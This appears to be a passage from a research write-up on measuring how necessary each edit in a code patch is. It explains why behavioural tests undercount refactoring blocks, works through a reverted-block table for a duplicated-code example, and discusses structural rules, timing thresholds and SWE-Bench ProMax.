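These totals combine gains and losses. Across the four systems, RECAP broke 93 working patches and repaired 121 failing ones. It therefore acts partly as a second attempt at fixing the bug, and using it on a working patch risks breaking that patch. Simply asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the patches also made them much smaller, but each repair system then solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

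### Why a refactoring needs a structural check

The necessity test doesn't work for refactorings. It requires a test that fails without the change, but reverting an entire refactoring patch breaks no behavioural test.

Submission C from the duplicated-block task has three blocks. One adds the new helper function, and the other two each replace a copy of the duplicated code with a call to it.

| Block reverted | Resulting program | Behavioural tests | Structural rules |
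|---|---|---|---|
| First call | The first function contains its old copy again | Pass | Fail |
| Second call | The second function contains its old copy again | Pass | Fail |
| Helper | Both functions call something that doesn't exist | Fail | Fail |

With behavioural tests alone, this clean refactoring has a necessity precision of 1/3. The helper counts as needed only because the calls depend on it. Once pruning has reverted both calls, the helper can be removed too, so no block is needed to preserve behaviour. A program that keeps removing blocks until it can remove no more would turn C into a null edit. Goel and colleagues' version, which always keeps one code block, would do worse, leaving the duplicated code with an unused helper beside it.

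Adding structural rules like those of Thillen and colleagues fixes this. A block would count as needed if reverting it broke a test or a rule that the full patch satisfied. C then scores 3/3. D, the version with needless rewriting, scores 3/9 if it has the same three blocks plus six independent ones that serve no purpose.

This combination also avoids the problem that lowered C's change precision to 58 per cent, where the rules matched the loop inside each duplicated block but missed the lines around it. Reverting a whole block restores both the loop and those lines, so the method counts them all as needed. But if the rules cover only one of the two copies, the call that replaced the other will look unneeded.

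For an optimisation, a timing threshold could replace the structural rules, and a block would count as needed if removing it slowed the program. Timing noise would make blocks with small benefits hard to judge, and the benchmark would have to time the program again for every block.

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) instead selects refactorings that tests can detect. Its tests must pass if and only if the agent has applied the refactoring correctly, so the original code fails them and the ordinary necessity test can work. Only 170 of 29,782 candidate commits passed its checks. Tests can detect a renamed public function or a new interface, but not an extracted private helper, which outside code can't see, so C would still need the structural rules.
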